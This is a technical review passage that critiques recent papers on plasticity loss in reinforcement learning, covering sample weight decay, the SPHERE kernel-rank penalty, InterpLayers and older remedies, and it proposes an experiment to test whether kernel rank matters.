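In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigate whether plasticity loss comes from how reinforcement learning restarts optimisation. They analyse fitted Q-iteration, in which the agent repeatedly adds an episode to its replay buffer, computes new targets and fits the network to them. Each round is a new regression problem, but the network starts from the previous round's solution instead of random weights.

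The paper attributes plasticity loss to two mechanisms, a collapse of kernel rank and a shrinking gradient. Earlier theorems guarantee that gradient descent fits the training data if the initial kernel is well-conditioned and stays stable during training. The paper argues that a sufficiently large, randomly initialised network has a full-rank kernel with probability 1, because rank-deficient parameter settings have zero volume in parameter space. Later rounds of training do not start from random weights, so full rank is "no longer guaranteed".

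This shows that a guarantee is missing, but not that rank falls. The theorems give sufficient conditions, and a network can learn without meeting them. In an infinitely wide network, where the kernel stays constant, starting from the last solution would not affect rank. The volume argument also covers only exact rank, so it allows an eigenvalue of $10^{-9}$ at any point in training. For ReLU networks of finite width, full rank is not quite certain even at initialization. In a one-hidden-layer network with $m$ hidden units, symmetric random weights and no biases, an input activates no units with probability $2^{-m}$, and its gradient is then zero.

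Wu and colleagues do prove a result about the gradient. After $k$ episodes, the newest one makes up $1/k$ of the data. Suppose the previous round ended at an exact minimum $\theta_{k-1}$. The older data then contribute no gradient under the old targets, which leaves

$$\nabla\mathcal L_k(\theta_{k-1})=\frac1k\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{k-1})+\text{a term for the change in targets}.$$

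The gradient from new data is a tenth of its full size after 10 episodes and a thousandth after 1,000. Wu and colleagues conclude that the whole gradient shrinks like $1/k$, but their derivation drops the term for changing targets. That term is zero at the last step of an episode, where there is no future value to estimate, but they do not prove that it shrinks at the same rate at earlier steps. The decay also requires the buffer to keep growing, because the newest episode's share stops falling once a buffer of fixed size is full.

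The shrinking comes from the data weights and would happen even if the kernel never changed. In the TD matrix $M=KD(I-\gamma P)$, it affects $D$ rather than $K$, where $D$ holds each state-action pair's share of the data.

### Sample weight decay leaves the rank claim untested

Their remedy, sample weight decay, draws recent transitions more often. Each transition has a weight

$$w=\max\!\Big(w_{\min},\,1-\frac{\text{age}}{T}\Big),$$

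and the probability of drawing it is proportional to $w$. A transition's weight therefore falls in a straight line with age until it reaches a minimum.

Wu and colleagues added this method to TD3 on five simulated robots, double DQN on three Atari games, and SAC on four difficult humanoid and dog tasks. They report improvements of 13.7% to 30.1% in the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. When they varied the number of gradient updates per environment step on a running humanoid, the gains ranged from 17.3% to 30.1% and were largest at five updates, the highest setting. To save time, they also tested a version that assigns weights to 2,000 groups of transitions instead of a million individual ones. It kept the performance gain and took about as long as uniform sampling, roughly 8.7 hours.

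They also tried the reverse, giving older transitions more weight. On the running humanoid, this led to smaller gradients and worse performance than uniform sampling. This result is good evidence that the age of the data matters, and it fits their theory about the gradient.

Their plasticity measure, GraMa, is less suited to testing that theory. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) introduced it to find units that receive little gradient. GraMa divides each unit's gradient by the average in its layer and counts the unit as inactive if the result is below a threshold. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, as in the $1/k$ argument, GraMa would not change. But it improved with sample weight decay, so the method must also have affected how gradients were distributed among units.

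The success of sample weight decay is little evidence about rank, because the method targets the other mechanism and the experiments track gradient size and GraMa instead of kernel rank. The recent transitions it favors also come from policies closer to the current one, which can make TD learning more stable with any kernel. Combining the method with shrink-and-perturb, which scales down the weights and adds noise, worked better on the humanoid running task than sample weight decay alone. Wu and colleagues take this to confirm that the two methods act through different mechanisms, but combining methods can also help when both act on the same mechanism and neither fixes it completely.

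### SPHERE regularises the features of expert networks

A mixture-of-experts policy contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes for a given input. *SPHERE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten experts and routes each input to two of them. It defines plasticity as the effective rank of the policy's kernel and uses a penalty to try to keep that rank high.

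Computing the kernel at every update would be too slow, so they use a proxy. They take each expert's activations in its last hidden layer, multiply them by the gate's weights and join them into one long vector per state. Averaging the outer products of these vectors over a batch gives a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and columns. The penalty is

$$\Big\|A-\frac{\operatorname{tr}A}{m}\,I\Big\|_F^2,$$

the sum of squared distances between the eigenvalues of $A$ and their mean. Eigenvalues of 3 and 1 give a penalty of 2, and equal eigenvalues give 0.

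To get from this proxy to the kernel, the derivation ignores interactions between layers, treats the gate's contribution as fixed and assumes that activations and backpropagated gradients are independent within a layer. It then concludes that the effective rank of a layer's contribution is at least the layer's number of parameters divided by the condition number of the approximated matrix. With a condition number of 1, this lower bound would equal the number of parameters. For one scalar output, however, the true rank cannot exceed the number of states in the batch, which may be much smaller. The bound therefore applies to the approximation and can fail for the kernel. The proof that the penalty evens out the eigenvalues also assumes that training can adjust $A$ directly, but it can only adjust the weights that produce $A$.

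Luo and colleagues also measured the kernel itself, using a fixed batch of states from a task outside the training sequence so that changes in the agent's own data wouldn't affect the comparison. The effective rank fell over training for ordinary PPO and three kinds of mixture-of-experts policy, but stayed higher with SPHERE. Across batches at one checkpoint, the proxy's effective rank had a correlation of 0.85 with the kernel's. Batches with more varied features therefore tend to have more varied gradients, but this doesn't show that a penalty on the features raises kernel rank. The measurements over training are better evidence for that.

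On a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, SPHERE raised the average success rate by 133% over the same policy without the penalty. On five humanoid-robot tasks from HumanoidBench, it raised the average success rate by 50%, from 0.36 to 0.54, over five random seeds. SPHERE also did better than LayerNorm, C-CHAIN and two other remedies on the same architecture.

When each humanoid task started from a new network, SPHERE still improved success by 36%. Luo and colleagues explain this gain by arguing that networks lose rank even within a single task, because PPO's data keep changing as the policy improves. The penalty may also help by making the experts more different from one another. When Luo and colleagues penalised each expert separately, without discouraging correlations between experts, success was only 0.40.

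Training can also reduce the penalty just by shrinking the network's features, because halving every entry of $A$ divides the penalty by four without making the eigenvalues any more equal. Smaller features shorten the gradient for the output weights. If the penalty were divided by $(\operatorname{tr}A)^2$, shrinking the features would no longer reduce it.

One ablation by Luo and colleagues could have tested the role of rank more directly, but they do not report kernel rank for it. Penalising every hidden expert layer gave a success rate of 0.42, while penalising only the last gave 0.54. They suggest that the extra penalties constrain the features too much. If kernel rank was higher when every layer was penalised, something other than rank must have limited success.

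### InterpLayers build a fixed path into the network

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning*, presented at ICML 2026 like SPHERE, changes the network instead of the loss. Its InterpLayers mix the output of a fixed path $r(x)$, which has no parameters, with that of a learned path $p(x)$. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$\alpha(x)\,p(x)+\big(1-\alpha(x)\big)\,r(x),$$

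where the network learns how $\alpha$ depends on the input. The fixed path limits how far a training step can move the output. The mixing weights also have gradients of their own, proportional to $p(x)-r(x)$, which add to the kernel.

The paper targets both churn and the collapse of kernel rank. It relies on a theoretical analysis of the architecture rather than on a proxy during training. The analysis gives an upper bound on churn and a contribution to rank that never reaches zero. That contribution could be as small as one direction, so this is much weaker than a guarantee of full rank. In tests where the inputs changed between tasks, InterpLayers outperformed similar gated architectures and did about as well as the leading methods, without any change to the optimiser. The gains persisted when InterpLayers were combined with other remedies.

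### Resets, normalisation and regularisation

Yuan and colleagues group the older remedies into resets, normalisation and regularisation. The table compares their direct effects on the kernel, as far as these follow from the formulas. The effects over a long training run can differ.

| Remedy | Gradient length | Overlap | Kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting units | Restores gradients to inactive units | Adds new, less correlated features | Sudden change at each reset |
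| LayerNorm | More even across inputs, but shrinks as weights grow | Can remove a shared average activation | Slows as weights grow |
| L2 penalty | Limits growth | Little direct effect | Limits growth in kernel size |
| L2 Init | Stays closer to its initial value | Stays closer to its initial value | Pulls the kernel back towards its start |
| Orthogonality penalty | Stays similar from layer to layer | Prevents layers from adding much overlap | Still allows the weights to rotate |

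LayerNorm and an L2 penalty complement each other. If LayerNorm directly follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient for those weights by $c$. This divides the layer's contribution to the kernel by $c^2$, so doubling the weights cuts it to a quarter. Weights that keep growing would slowly stop the layer from learning, and the L2 penalty prevents this. Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that the combination addressed plasticity loss in all the classification problems they considered.

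An L2 penalty alone does little to reduce the overlap between gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the weights by the same factor changes the length of every gradient but not the angles between them. The shrinking step in shrink-and-perturb also leaves these angles unchanged, so any reduction in overlap has to come from the noise.

Orthogonality penalties keep the singular values of each weight matrix close to one another. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) recommends them as a practical substitute for controlling the kernel when the next task is unknown. Dynamical isometry means that the network roughly preserves the lengths and angles of signals passing through it. In a deep linear network with $L$ square orthogonal layers, the kernel for each output is exactly $L$ times the inner product of the inputs. Adding layers therefore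 doesn't make inputs overlap more, but it also doesn't separate inputs that were nearly identical to begin with.

Resetting inactive units does not guarantee a high kernel rank. In Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, ReDo-PPO kept the number of inactive units close to zero. But active units can still respond to every input in nearly the same way, and then they add little to the kernel's rank. In an earlier comparison on small problems, Lyle and colleagues found that smoothing the loss landscape, for example with LayerNorm, sometimes preserved plasticity better than resetting the last layer.

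Results also depend on the type of reinforcement learning. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested many remedies on agents that learn only from fresh experience. Several that had worked in other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing. A group of methods that the paper calls "regenerative" helped consistently.

### An experiment that would isolate rank

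To show that rank itself matters, an experiment has to raise rank while holding gradient length, step size and weight norm fixed. This is difficult with a penalty but easy with extra units. The experiment could start with two copies of a checkpoint that learns poorly and add 256 ReLU units to the last hidden layer of each, with outgoing weights of zero so that the network's outputs stay the same. The new units would get different random incoming weights in one copy and identical incoming weights in the other.

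The new units can add as many as 256 directions to the kernel if their weights differ, but only one if they are identical. The two networks have the same outputs and number of parameters. Their weight norms are also equal if all the incoming weight vectors have the same length, and their kernels have the same trace if the repeated unit is chosen to have an average response. Identical units stay identical under gradient descent or Adam unless something adds noise. Both copies should then train with the same step lengths and weight norms. The step size has to be small enough for the copy with identical units, whose largest kernel eigenvalue will usually be higher.

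If the copy with varied units learns random targets faster, that only confirms the kernel formula. How well the two copies learn the agent's real next task matters more. If they learn it equally well, the missing directions were not limiting the agent's learning.

A simpler control for C-CHAIN would replace the perpendicular part of the penalty's gradient with a random perpendicular vector of the same length. This would have a similar effect on Adam's step sizes without reducing churn. Another experiment could record the step lengths and weight norms of a C-CHAIN run and impose them on ordinary PPO, to show how much of the gain those two factors explain.

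The experiment also needs a control that improves learning without raising rank. Sample weight decay is a good candidate because it acts on the data. If it restored learning while kernel rank on fixed probe states stayed low, high rank would not be necessary for that task. For critics, the control could be PreQN, which corrects for overlap in the update and is not designed to change the kernel.

Existing studies include parts of this design. Tang and colleagues separate the two directions of their penalty, but they do not hold gradient length or weight norm fixed. Luo and colleagues measure kernel rank on fixed states, but their penalty can also change the size of the features. Wu and colleagues' method could serve as the matched control, but they report no rank measurements for it.

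Timing is weaker evidence than any of these experiments. Prakash and colleagues found that the Hessian spectrum collapses before a network fails on a new task, but the collapse could be an early symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues found similar kernel patterns in networks that had lost plasticity for different reasons, which is also compatible with rank being only a symptom. They recommend the kernel as a diagnostic tool and note that regularising it directly is not straightforward.
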